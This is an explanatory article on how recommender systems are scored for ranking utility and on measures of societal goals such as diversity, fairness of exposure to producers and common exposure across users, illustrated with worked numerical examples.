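# Trade-offs between ranking utility and societal goals such as common exposure in recommender systems

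## How recommender systems are scored, and which societal goals the scores leave out

A recommender system is software that picks a short ordered list of items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse, such as films on a streaming service, songs, news articles, products or job adverts. Developers tune these systems, and researchers compare them, mostly by *ranking utility*, which is how well each list matches what the user appears to want. A system with high ranking utility can still have effects that few people would choose. It may show each person a narrow range of items, send most of the attention to a few producers, or leave a population with little that everyone has seen. This last effect is a lack of *common exposure*, the extent to which users in a population see the same content or the same categories of content. How far societal goals such as common exposure conflict with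 ranking utility depends partly on what the usual scores measure.

### From logged behaviour to a ranked list

Scoring starts from a log of users' past behaviour. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, write each entry as a triple (u, i, τ) of a user, an item, and details such as the action and the time. Some entries are explicit signals of preference, such as star ratings. Most are implicit, such as clicks or purchases, and give only indirect evidence. A researcher can infer very little from a missing entry, since the user may dislike the item or may never have come across it.

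Researchers then clean the log, often by k-core pruning, which removes every user and item with fewer than k interactions. This makes training easier, but it also removes the most obscure items before testing, which matters in studies of who gets attention.

A model trained on the cleaned log scores each user-item pair. The system sorts the items by score and shows the top few. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2023) describes a two-stage approach for platforms with hundreds of millions of items, where scoring every item is too slow. A lightweight candidate generator first narrows the catalogue, and a ranker then orders the remaining items. Any item the generator drops gets no exposure.

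Five algorithms often appear in comparisons of recommender systems. Popularity ranking recommends the items with the most interactions to every user. Random ranking orders the catalogue by chance. Nearest-neighbour methods predict a user's interest in an item from the ratings of similar users, or from that user's ratings of similar items. Matrix factorisation represents each user and each item as a short list of numbers learned from the interaction log, and predicts preference from the dot product of the two lists. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a user's whole record and then reconstructs it. It recommends items that are missing from the record but score highly in the reconstruction.

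A conventional system does the final sorting separately for each user. It takes no account of what it has recommended to anyone else, as *Fast Online Ranking with Fairness of Exposure* (Usunier, Do and Dohmatob, 2022) points out. If the objective includes an item's total exposure across all users, the best list for one user depends on what the others get.

### Precision, recall and NDCG

Researchers score a system by hiding part of the log, training the model on the rest, and checking whether it ranks the hidden items near the top. Hidden items that the user liked count as relevant, and everything else counts as irrelevant.

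*Precision* at k is the share of the top k items that are relevant. *Recall* at k is the share of the user's relevant items that appear in the top k. *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2008) objects that users of a real system cannot judge recall, since they do not know what is missing from the list.

Neither measure depends on the order of items within the top k. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or *NDCG*, does. It gives the item at position r a weight of 1/log₂(r+1), adds up the weights of the relevant items, and divides by the highest total that any ordering could have reached. The result lies between 0 and 1. Take a user with three hidden relevant items and a five-item list that has two of them, at positions 2 and 5:

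| Position | Weight | Relevant in this list? | Contribution | Contribution in the ideal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | no | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | yes | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.50 | no | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.43 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.39 | yes | 0.39 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.02 | 2.13 |

NDCG is 1.02/2.13, or 0.48. Precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/3. If the two relevant items move up to positions 1 and 2, precision and recall don't change, but NDCG rises to 0.77.

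All three scores count items with no rating in the log as irrelevant. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) warns that the scores therefore understate how good a system is. The effect is probably largest for systems that suggest unfamiliar items, because users have had little chance to rate them.

### How far down the list people read

NDCG's weights stand for a plain fact about lists: people pay more attention to the top. A *browsing model* makes the assumption explicit by giving a probability that the user stops at each position. The most common one in this field comes from rank-biased precision, a search-engine metric. Moffat, Bailey and colleagues (2015), in *INST*, set out its logic. The user always looks at the first item. After each item the user moves on to the next with a fixed probability, here written γ, and otherwise stops. To stop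 at position k, the user must have moved on k−1 times and then quit, so

Pr(k) = (1−γ)γ^(k−1).

The parameter γ is called patience. On a long list, the average user reads 1/(1−γ) items, which is five when γ is 0.8 and two when γ is 0.5.

An item's *exposure* is the chance that a user sees it. A user sees position k by getting at least that far, which has probability γ^(k−1). *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) uses this formula for exposure. The chance of seeing a position is higher than the chance of stopping there. With γ at 0.8, 41% of users see position 5, but only 8% stop at it.

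Other models of exposure give different results. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) takes exposure at position j as 1/log(1+j), the same shape as NDCG's weights. With base-2 logarithms, an item in tenth place gets 0.29 of the top item's exposure. Under rank-biased precision, it gets 0.13 with γ at 0.8 and about 0.002 with γ at 0.5. A researcher who puts little-known producers in tenth place can therefore report a modest success or almost none, depending on the model. Both formulas assume that how far users read doesn't depend on the quality of the items. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) considers an alternative in which the chance of reaching a position depends on how many relevant items came before it.

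### Offline tests and live trials

Scoring a system on hidden log entries is an *offline* test, because no user sees the new recommendations. In an *A/B test*, a running service randomly assigns real users to different versions and compares their behavior, such as how much they click, watch or buy.

Most published studies rely on offline tests. Mancino and colleagues cite a count that puts the share above 70%. The share is higher in work on calibration, which means matching the mix of categories in a user's list to the mix in that user's past consumption. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) found that 88% of calibration studies were offline, 8% used recruited participants, and one paper ran a live experiment. Offline tests are more common mainly because live experiments are hard to run. According to Jeunen and colleagues, a company running an A/B test must bring the new system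 up to production standard, wait days or weeks for a clear result, and risk giving its users a worse service in the meantime. Academics seldom have a platform to test on.

Offline results also depend on how researchers split the log into training and test data. If they hide entries at random, the model may train on a user's later behaviour and then be tested on earlier behaviour. Splitting by date avoids this. No split can show how users would respond to the new recommendations, because the log records behaviour under an older system. Mancino and colleagues list feedback loops and the influence of recommendations on later behaviour among the things an offline test leaves out. This is a known problem for measuring ranking utility, but it is more serious for societal goals because they concern what people end up watching and sharing after long use.

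Jeunen and colleagues tested whether offline scores predict live results on utility, using a large platform. DCG, the unnormalised version of NDCG, tracked the live reward closely over time when corrected for what the old system had shown, but NDCG did not. When they compared versions of the system, both scores changed in the same direction as the live result, though DCG could detect significant improvements more readily.

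They also prove that normalising DCG can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose one user has a single relevant item and another has three. System X puts the first user's item first (DCG 1.00) and one of the second user's items third (0.50). System Y puts the first user's item third (0.50) and two of the second user's items second and third (1.13). Y has the higher average DCG, 0.82 to 0.75. Dividing by each user's ideal DCG more than halves the second user's scores, and X then has the higher average NDCG, 0.62 to 0.52. Studies of the trade-off usually measure utility with NDCG, so a small reported loss of NDCG is weak evidence about what users would lose in practice.

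### Three goals that the scores omit

A system's NDCG is the mean of its users' individual scores. Each user's score depends only on that user's list and hidden items, so it doesn't change when other users see different recommendations. NDCG also ignores what kinds of items the relevant ones are, so five thrillers score as well as five films from different genres if the user liked them all. It therefore leaves out at least three things that people may want from a recommender.

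One societal goal the scores leave out is *individual diversity*, how varied the content is that a single user sees. Another is the spread of exposure across producers. Rampisela gives the example of a musician who earns royalties when a streaming service recommends a song and someone plays it. If the service recommends the same few songs to everyone, most musicians get nothing. A third goal is common exposure. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) argues for it from the principles of public service broadcasting, and proposes measuring it as the probability that every user becomes familiar with a chosen category of content.

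People often call all three goals "diversity", but a system can achieve any one of them and miss the other two. For example, a catalogue might have six films, each by a different producer: two dramas (D1, D2), two comedies (C1, C2) and two documentaries (F1, F2). Three users get two films each. Every user would like all six, so any recommendation is equally accurate.

| System | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Two genres in every list? | Every producer shown? | A film that all three see? |
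|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | D1, C1 | C1, F1 | F1, D1 | yes | no | no |
| Spread | D1, D2 | C1, C2 | F1, F2 | no | yes | no |
| Shared | D1, D2 | D1, D2 | D1, D2 | no | no | yes |

All three systems have a precision and NDCG of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so a developer could not use these utility scores to choose between them. Popularity ranking produces Shared if the two most popular films are dramas. Personalisation can produce Spread when each user's history leans towards one genre. Spread has the highest possible *aggregate diversity*, the variety of content across all users together, although no single user sees more than one genre.

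Some of the goals are compatible. Giving everyone D1 and C1 provides variety and a shared experience, while giving the three users D1 and C1, F1 and D2, and C2 and F2 respectively provides variety and a place for every producer. No algorithm can provide both a shared film and a place for every producer here, because showing one film to all three users fills three of the six slots and leaves three for the other five films. Lists of three would make room for both. Limited space can therefore force a trade-off between societal goals even when ranking utility is not a factor.

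Measuring more things is not enough, because how a measure combines users matters too. Ferraro and colleagues observe that most diversity and fairness measures are also averages over users, so a narrow list for one person can be offset by a varied list for another. But if the goal of common exposure is for everyone to have seen something, one person seeing more does not make up for another missing it.

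Habit and a lack of data help explain why research has left these goals aside. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) write in *De-centering the (Traditional) user* that the field has evaluated "almost exclusively" the experience of the person receiving recommendations. Their example of a music service also involves songwriters, record labels, the service itself and concert venue owners, and these parties' interests can conflict. For instance, the service may earn more by favouring popular artists, which makes it harder for little-known ones to build an audience. Standard datasets contain almost no information about these other parties.

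### The Pareto frontier

Comparing systems on two scores requires a new definition of "better". The usual one comes from economics and engineering. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) applies it to recommenders. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both scores and strictly better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so raising one score from there means lowering the other.

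Four hypothetical systems illustrate the trade-off between NDCG and common exposure, both measured from 0 to 1. System A scores 0.50 on NDCG and 0.10 on common exposure, B scores 0.45 and 0.30, C scores 0.40 and 0.25, and D scores 0.20 and 0.60. B beats C on both measures, so nobody who cares about these two scores has a reason to pick C. A, B and D form the frontier, which slopes down from left to right on a chart with NDCG on the horizontal axis and common exposure on the vertical axis. Moving from A to B lowers NDCG by 0.05 and raises common exposure by 0.20. Moving from B to D lowers NDCG by another 0.25 and raises common exposure by 0.30, a much smaller gain relative to the NDCG lost. The frontier shows the size of these trade-offs but not which of them are worth making.

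The average of the two scores depends on their scales, which are unrelated. D has the best average here, 0.40, but if the researchers had defined common exposure so that every value was half as large, B would have the best average and D the worst. That change would not affect which options dominate others. Rampisela and colleagues, who work with relevance and fairness to items, give an example with three models in which the one with the best average lies farthest from the middle of the frontier. They propose measuring the distance to a chosen point on the frontier instead, though someone still has to choose that point.

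A frontier drawn through tested systems also shows only the best trade-offs among those systems. Comparing every possible set of lists is infeasible, so Rampisela and colleagues approximate the true frontier from the hidden data. They start with the most relevant lists possible, then repeatedly replace the most-recommended item with one that has had little or no exposure, until exposure is as even as the number of slots allows. They record the relevance and exposure scores along the way. A system on the frontier of a published comparison may fall well short of this approximate frontier. Part of that gap can't be closed, because a working system has no access to the hidden data.

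## Measuring diversity and the spread of exposure

To plot a societal goal against ranking utility, researchers must quantify the goal. They can choose from many measures of diversity and exposure, and two measures can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders. Each measure captures a different aspect of who sees what and misses others.

### The variety in one list

The most common measure of individual diversity is *intra-list distance*, or ILD. A researcher chooses a distance d(i, j) between any two items, for example by comparing their genres or their text, and averages it over all pairs in a list S of k items:

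ILD(S) = 2/(k(k−1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs.

Intra-list distance (ILD) is the average distance between pairs of items in a list, so it can be high even when the list contains duplicates. Suppose a news service places articles on a political scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and recommends four of them. Two articles at 0 and two at 1 give an ILD of 0.67. Articles at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 give only 0.56, although they cover the whole scale. In *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) prove that the list with the highest possible ILD can contain identical items. They also found many near-duplicates when they maximised ILD on real film and shopping data. They compare ILD with *dispersion*, the smallest distance between any two items in the list, which is 0 for the first set of articles and 0.33 for the second. However, a single pair of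 near-duplicates brings dispersion close to 0, even in a long and otherwise varied list.

*Shannon entropy* needs only category labels. If p(c) is the share of the list in category c, then

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

A list of only thrillers has an entropy of 0, and a list spread evenly over four genres has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy depends only on how the items are labelled, so a list that is half crime and half thriller scores the same as one that is half crime and half documentary. Entropy and basic ILD don't depend on order, so a lone documentary counts as much in tenth place as in first. Ferraro and colleagues use expected ILD, which applies a browsing model so that pairs near the top count for more.

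Neither measure takes account of whether the user likes anything in the list, and ten random films will usually do well on both. *Sudden Death* (2019) objects that people seldom want diversity for its own sake. They want a varied list because it is more likely to contain something that suits them. *α-NDCG*, a measure from search-engine research, builds in this idea by reducing the credit for a relevant item when relevant items of the same category stand above it. The item at position r earns

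gain(r) = rel(r) × Σ (1−α)^m(c), summed over the item's categories c,

where rel(r) is 1 for a relevant item and 0 otherwise, and m(c) is the number of relevant items of category c higher up. The gains then go through NDCG's position weights and normalisation. With α at 0.5, three thrillers that the user likes earn 1, 0.5 and 0.25, or 1.44 after weighting. Three liked films from different genres earn 2.13. Three films from different genres that the user doesn't like earn nothing.

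α-NDCG depends on utility through the factor rel(r). A system can raise its score by finding more relevant thrillers, without adding any variety, but it gains nothing from introducing an unfamiliar genre unless the held-out part of the log contains a record of the user liking it. Because both axes of a chart of α-NDCG against NDCG depend on relevance, the conflict between diversity and utility will tend to look milder than it would with ILD or entropy.

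Calibration compares the list with the user's past. Let p(c) be the share of category c in the user's history and q(c) its share in the list. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) log₂(p(c)/q(c)),

is 0 when the two mixes are the same and grows as they move apart. If the list omits a category from the history, the formula divides by zero, so researchers first blend a little of p into q. Take a user whose history is 70% drama and 30% comedy. A list split evenly between the two scores 0.12. A list of nothing but drama scores 1.64 if the researcher blends in 1% of the history, and 2.63 with 0.1%, so an arbitrary technical choice has a large effect on how bad the omission looks. Calibration also can't widen anyone's range: a user who has watched only dramas gets a perfectly calibrated list of dramas.

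### How exposure falls across the catalogue

A service can give every user a varied list and still draw all the lists from the same few hundred items. Measures of aggregate diversity detect this by pooling all users' recommendations.

*Coverage* is the share of catalogue items that the system recommends to at least one user. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, point out that an item shown once counts as much as an item shown to everybody. The number of slots also limits coverage. In a test with 100 users and ten slots each, no algorithm can cover more than 10% of a catalogue of 10,000 items.

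The *Gini index*, which economists use for income inequality, takes account of amounts. Sort the n items from least to most exposed and call their exposures x₁ to xₙ. Then

G = Σ (2j−n−1)xⱼ / (n Σ xⱼ).

It is 0 when every item gets the same exposure and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all of it. Entropy can describe the same distribution, where p is now each item's share of all the slots. Higher entropy means a more even spread.

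Gini and entropy can rank two systems in opposite orders. Suppose a service has 190 users, 20 films and two slots per user. System A shows one film to every user and divides the other 190 slots evenly among the remaining 19 films. System B divides all 380 slots evenly among ten films and never shows the other ten.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Times each film appears | 190 for one film, 10 for each of the other 19 | 38 for each of ten films, 0 for the other ten |
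| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Gini index (lower is more even) | (19×190 − 19×10)/7,600 = 0.45 | (100×38)/7,600 = 0.50 |
| Entropy (higher is more even) | ½ log₂2 + ½ log₂38 = 3.12 bits | log₂10 = 3.32 bits |

System A is more even by the Gini index, but B is more even by entropy. They differ because the ten films that get no slots weigh heavily in B's Gini index, while the one film that takes half the slots weighs heavily in A's entropy. A producer of one of those ten films has good reason to prefer the Gini index here. Neither index measures whether users have a film in common, as all 190 users of system A do.

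*Average popularity* measures how well known the recommended items already were. *SPADE* (Vente, Peirsman and colleagues, 2026) defines an item's popularity as its number of past interactions divided by that of the most popular item. Many studies report the inverse and call it novelty. Low average popularity doesn't imply an even spread of exposure. For example, a system that recommends the same two obscure films to everyone has a very low average popularity and a Gini index close to its maximum.

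Recommending obscure items that nobody wants also improves a novelty score. Vente and colleagues avoid this by counting only recommendations that match items in the user's hidden log, and scoring each by how far it is from popular and familiar choices. For example, one user in their tests had watched *Retroactive*, a science-fiction film with a popularity of 0.005, although only 9% of the user's history was science fiction. A system that recommended the film to this user would have earned a high score. Because the score excludes useless recommendations, it partly measures accuracy, as α-NDCG does.

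### What counts as fair to producers

Treating a Gini index of 0 as the ideal assumes that every item should get the same exposure. Many researchers instead prefer exposure proportional to quality. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, write both standards as targets. If n items share a total exposure of E, each item's target is E/n under *equal exposure* and E × q/Q under *quality-weighted exposure*. Here q is the item's quality, defined as the sum of its value to every user, and Q is the total quality of all the items. Unfairness is the typical gap between the items' actual exposure and their targets. If two songs with qualities of 30 and 10 share 100 units of exposure, their targets are 50 each under equal exposure, and 75 and 25 under quality-weighted exposure.

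Equal exposure can lower users' utility, because it shows them items that few of them want. Quality-weighting is meant to reduce this loss, but Do and colleagues prove that it can lower users' utility and make exposure more unequal at the same time. Suppose three users get one song each. Songs A, B and C are worth 1 to the first, second and third user respectively. A is also worth 0.8 to each of the second and third users, and all other values are 0. Giving each user their favourite produces a total utility of 3 and equal exposure for every song. But A's quality is 2.6, because it is the second choice of two users, while B and C each have a quality of 1. Quality-weighting therefore requires A to have 57% of the exposure. The system has to show A to users who would rather hear B or C, and total utility falls to 2.86.

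Quality is also hard to observe. A platform estimates it from logged clicks, and items that were shown more in the past have had more chances to be clicked. Allocating exposure in proportion to estimated quality may therefore preserve their advantage.

Both targets treat each item as a separate producer, so under equal exposure a record label with 1,000 songs gets 1,000 times as much exposure as a musician with one. The totals also don't show which users saw an item. A job advert could meet its target for total exposure even if the system showed it only to men. Usunier and colleagues propose a further standard, *balanced exposure to user groups*, under which an item should reach each group to a similar degree. In their example, men and women should be equally likely to see a job advert.

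### Measures based on theories of democracy

*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) describes a gap between two ideas of diversity. Computer science usually treats it as a distance between items, while media scholarship ties it to what citizens need from the news. The paper proposes five measures to close the gap. In *RADio* (2024), Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues express all five through one formula, which compares Q, the mix of content in a list, with P, a reference mix.

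The formula uses the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

JS(P, Q) = H((P+Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where H is entropy. It lies between 0 and 1 and, unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, stays the same when P and Q change places. RADio uses its square root. To allow for readers' attention, it gives the article at position r a weight of 1/r when working out Q, so the top article in a list of four counts for 48% of the mix.

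The reference depends on the goal. Calibration uses the user's reading history. Three other measures use the pool of articles available at the time: *activation* concerns emotional tone, *representation* concerns political viewpoints, and *alternative voices* concerns whether the people in the articles belong to minorities. The fifth measure, *fragmentation*, compares users' lists with each other.

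A high score is not necessarily good. Vrijenhoek and colleagues take four models of democracy from the legal scholar Natali Helberger and set out what each would require:

| Model | Purpose of news | Divergence from the user's usual topics | Emotional tone | Share for each viewpoint | Minority voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Serve personal interests and autonomy | low | – | – | – |
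| Participatory | Equip people to act as citizens | high | medium | in proportion to the supply | medium |
| Deliberative | Support reasoned debate | – | low | equal | – |
| Critical | Challenge the status quo | – | high | inverse to the supply | high |

RADio's main advantage over ILD is that an editor has to choose a model before interpreting the scores, which makes the value judgement explicit. Its formula still has a serious weakness, because a divergence doesn't show which way a list differs from the supply. Suppose 20% of the available articles feature minority voices. Ignoring positions, a list with none of them scores 0.33, and a list in which they make up 60% scores 0.35. An editor using the critical model would want the second list and reject the first, but the scores barely differ. *D-RDW* (2025), which tests a news recommender on Danish data, aims for large divergences because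 the supply of articles mentions political parties unequally. But a list even more unequal than the supply could also produce a large divergence. A newsroom that wants equal shares would do better to measure the distance from an equal split, where a low score always means that the shares are close to equal.

The scores also depend on how researchers label the articles. Vrijenhoek and colleagues count a person as a minority voice if software finds the name in an article but can't match it to a Wikipedia page, a method they call "largely oversimplified". Even when the labels are reliable, scores can also depend on how specific the categories are. When the team measured calibration with subcategories such as American football instead of broad categories such as sport, the average divergence for the same lists rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8.

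### Averages across users

Researchers usually score a system's diversity, like its NDCG, by averaging over users, so one user's varied list can offset another's narrow one. Suppose one system gives each of three users a list with an ILD of 0.5, while another gives them lists with ILDs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0. Both systems have a mean ILD of 0.5, although the second gives the third user a list of near-identical items.

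*Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025) instead proposes requiring every user's ILD to reach a chosen minimum. With the minimum set at 0.3, the first system passes and the second fails. This rule protects the worst-served user, but one outlier among millions of users can make a system fail. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest plotting the distribution of users' scores, which shows how many users a system serves badly and lets researchers check whether those users have anything in common.

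Some averages are more sensitive to individual users who see little of a category. Ferraro and colleagues examine one such average, the mean Kullback-Leibler divergence between an even mix of categories and each user's list. Because the formula contains logarithms, this mean ranks systems in the same order as multiplying all the users' category shares together. One user with almost nothing from a category makes the product tiny, and only very large gains elsewhere can offset that.

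### Agreement between measures, and with users

Most studies of fairness to individual items report only one measure, according to Rampisela and colleagues, so it matters whether another would have given the same answer. They scored seven algorithms on several datasets. On data from the music site Last.fm, four of them came out as follows:

| Algorithm | Coverage | Entropy (rescaled to 0–1) | Gini index |
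|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.433 | 0.595 | 0.908 |
| BPR, a method that learns from pairs of items | 0.428 | 0.656 | 0.8848 |
| NGCF, a neural network on the user-item graph | 0.399 | 0.661 | 0.8851 |
| MultiVAE, an autoencoder | 0.683 | 0.763 | 0.781 |

The autoencoder ranks first on all three measures, but the order of the other algorithms varies. Nearest neighbours comes second on coverage and last on the other two, while BPR and NGCF change places between entropy and Gini, though the difference in Gini is too small to matter. The autoencoder recommends 68% of the catalogue to at least one user, but it shows many of those items only rarely, so its Gini index of 0.78 still indicates severe inequality. The standard entropy formula gave no value for any algorithm in these tests because it required the logarithm of zero for items that never appeared, so Rampisela and colleagues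 had to leave those items out of the sum.

Measures of individual diversity can differ much more. Ferraro and colleagues ranked systems by several measures and compared each ranking with the one from their commonality metric, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For films, τ was 0.73 for expected ILD but −0.06 for α-NDCG, much closer to NDCG's −0.21. Leaving ties aside, these figures imply that expected ILD and α-NDCG put at least 40% of the pairs of film systems in opposite orders. The same calculation gives minimums of 26% for books and 17% for music. Some of this disagreement may come from the labels, because the study based ILD on genres and α-NDCG on under-represented categories such as films by female directors. Still, a reported gain in "diversity" on one of these measures is weak evidence of a gain on the other.

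For news, Vrijenhoek and colleagues compared ILD with the RADio measures on data from Microsoft News. Four neural recommenders had almost the same ILD, between 0.984 and 0.990, because any two articles share few words. Their RADio scores were also mostly similar, with topic calibration between 0.57 and 0.58. However, the RADio measures did distinguish the neural recommenders from random selection, which scored 0.66 on calibration and about twice as high as they did on representation.

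A consistent measure can still miss what users notice. The textbook chapter *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a 2005 experiment by Ziegler and co-authors in which participants noticed when researchers varied the range of topics in a list. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) cites work by Ge, Jannach and Gedikli showing that the order of the diverse items can also significantly change how varied a list seems. Basic ILD and entropy don't capture this effect because they don't depend on order.

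Researchers can also ask users how varied they find the recommendations. In *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (2026), participants rated whether a film recommender's suggestions covered different moods and tastes, and the researchers separately calculated the entropy of the films participants chose. Entropy, ILD and the Simpson index showed consistent trends, but all three measure the films rather than users' impressions, so their agreement is little evidence of whether people found the suggestions varied.

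The more important test of the democratic measures is whether they correspond to anything readers value. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, report that reader trials of the activation and alternative voices measures found limited effects, and little interest in extreme versions of a critical recommender. They plan to ask a nationally representative sample of Australians to rate articles for their value to the public, and to use the ratings to score other news. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO already polls thousands of viewers a day about the public value of what they have watched, and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender.

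## Measuring common exposure across users

Intra-list distance and calibration score each user's list separately, while coverage and the Gini index pool all users' lists. None of these metrics shows whether the same content reached everyone. Researchers measure this in two main ways. Ferraro and colleagues' *commonality* metric measures how familiar the whole population becomes with a chosen category of content. Other metrics measure how much the lists of two users overlap. A system can score very well on one of these measures and zero on the other.

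### Choosing categories and measuring familiarity

To measure commonality, editors first choose categories that everyone should encounter, such as films by women or films from West Africa. Ferraro and colleagues prefer this to a statistical search for neglected categories, which might select content that contributes little to shared cultural experience. Editors' authority to make this choice is disputed. In the experiments, the researchers chose the categories themselves, with ten for music, nine for books and a longer list for films. Most were defined by region, gender or independent production.

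The next step is to calculate *familiarity*, the share of a category's items that a user can expect to have seen by the time they stop browsing. Let R(k) be the share of the category's items that appear in the top k positions. The metric uses the browsing model from rank-biased precision, so

F = Σ (1−γ)γ^(k−1) × R(k), summed over every position k in the list.

Suppose a catalogue has four items, two of them in the category, and γ is 0.5. A user stops at the four positions with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. If the category's items are at ranks 1 and 2, a user who stops at the first has seen half the category, and anyone who stops later has seen all of it:

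F = 0.5×0.5 + 0.25×1 + 0.125×1 + 0.0625×1 = 0.6875.

If the items are at ranks 3 and 4, familiarity is only 0.125×0.5 + 0.0625×1, or 0.125.

On a long list, the formula reduces to the average exposure of the category's items. Familiarity therefore depends on how much of the category a user sees, while most fairness and diversity measures depend on how much of the list the category fills. If the top three films in a list are West African and γ is 0.8, familiarity with West African film is 0.24 when the catalogue has ten such films and 0.0024 when it has a thousand.

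### Multiplying across users

The commonality of a system for one category is the product of all m users' familiarity:

C = F₁ × F₂ × … × F_m.

Ferraro and colleagues interpret this product as a probability, which requires assuming that users browse independently and that an expected share can serve as a probability. Under the second assumption, a user who is certain to see half the category gets the same 0.5 as a user with an even chance of seeing all of it or none. The formula does not specify how much of the category a user must see to count as familiar with it.

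The reason for multiplying across users is *cultural citizenship*, the idea that people belong fully to a society only if its shared culture represents them. Ferraro and colleagues cite the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who argued that the quality of life of ethnic minorities depends on the whole society knowing about their experience. On this view, a system that shows Black cinema only to people who already watch it is inadequate, even if they watch a great deal of it. A product over users penalises such a system, which an average would reward.

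The four-item catalogue shows the difference. Three systems place the category's two items as follows:

| System | Ranks for user 1 | Ranks for user 2 | Familiarity of each user | Mean | Commonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 0.6875 and 0.125 | 0.406 | 0.086 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 0.3125 and 0.3125 | 0.313 | 0.098 |
| C | 1 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

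A has a higher mean than B because user 1 sees so much of the category. B scores higher than A on commonality because it treats the two users alike, and C scores higher still.

B narrowly beats A only because the formula leaves out the one-in-sixteen chance that a user reads past the fourth item. If those readers counted as having seen both items, A and B would tie at 0.141. C would still beat A, by 0.176 to 0.141, despite having a lower mean. On a list of thousands of items, the chance of reading past the end is too small to matter.

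Multiplying familiarity across many users gives extremely small numbers. The film data has 6,040 users, and if each had a familiarity of 0.5, commonality would be about 10^−1818, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Researchers therefore sum the logarithms of users' familiarity, which puts systems in the same order. They could also use the geometric mean, the m-th root of the product, which stays on a readable scale. The geometric mean is 0.29 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.35 for C.

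### Combining several categories

Editors usually choose more than one category. In *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022) took the mean of the categories' commonality scores. They warned that one category can have an exponentially larger score than the rest and dominate the mean. Suppose 100 users each have a familiarity of 0.2 with one category and 0.1 with another. The first category's commonality is 2^100 (about 10^30) times the second's. The system could drop the second category without visibly changing the mean, which defeats the purpose of choosing several categories.

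The extended version of the paper instead uses a *Borda count*, a voting method. It ranks the systems by commonality within each category, giving 1 point to the best, 2 to the next and so on. The system with the lowest total across categories wins. Editors can give more weight to the categories they care more about.

This stops any category from dominating, but it discards the size of the differences, and a system's total depends on which other systems are in the comparison. Take four systems and three categories:

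| System | Rank in category 1 | Rank in category 2 | Rank in category 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| X | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

X wins when Y and Z, the two worst systems, are included. If the researchers leave them out, W gets 1, 1 and 2 points and X gets 2, 2 and 1, so W wins with the lower total, 4 to 5, even though neither W nor X has changed. A Borda total also has no meaning for a single system, so a broadcaster could not use it to track its own recommender from month to month. The broadcaster would have to report each category's score separately, which Ferraro and colleagues also allow.

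### A user who misses out

Ferraro and colleagues call the metric "very conservative", because one user with little chance of seeing the category lowers the score for the entire system. The size of the drop depends on the length of the lists.

If a service shows each user 20 films and one user's list has none from the category, that user's familiarity is 0, and so is the product across users. Any service with millions of users would probably have at least one such person. Every system would then score 0, whether it failed one user or half the population.

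The original definition avoids zeros by ranking the whole catalogue for each user, so that every item has a nonzero chance of exposure. But then gains for other users can offset the loss to a user who misses out, although the product penalizes that loss more than a mean would. Suppose the category has a single film, γ is 0.5, and everyone has the film in second place. Moving it to 34th place for one user, who will now almost certainly never see it, divides commonality by 2^32. Moving it from second to first place for another user doubles commonality. It therefore takes 32 such users to cancel the loss, a small number in a population of thousands, whereas under a plain average it would take one.

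Reporting the share of users whose familiarity exceeds a minimum would avoid both problems, but someone would have to set that minimum, as with a minimum level of individual diversity.

### What familiarity leaves out

Large categories are hard to cover. With γ at 0.8, a user reads five items on average, so the total exposure in a list is five, however long the list is. Familiarity with a category of 500 items can't rise above 5/500, or 0.01, even if the system recommends nothing else, while a category of three items can reach 0.81. Categories also compete for the same five units of exposure, unless they have items in common. The Borda count compares systems only within a category, which keeps this from distorting comparisons between categories but doesn't make large ones easier to cover. Editors can help by selecting part of a category, such as 20 films by women instead of all of them. Ferraro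 and colleagues simulated this by randomly shrinking the largest category and, separately, by shrinking all categories to similar sizes. They report that commonality behaved consistently under these policies.

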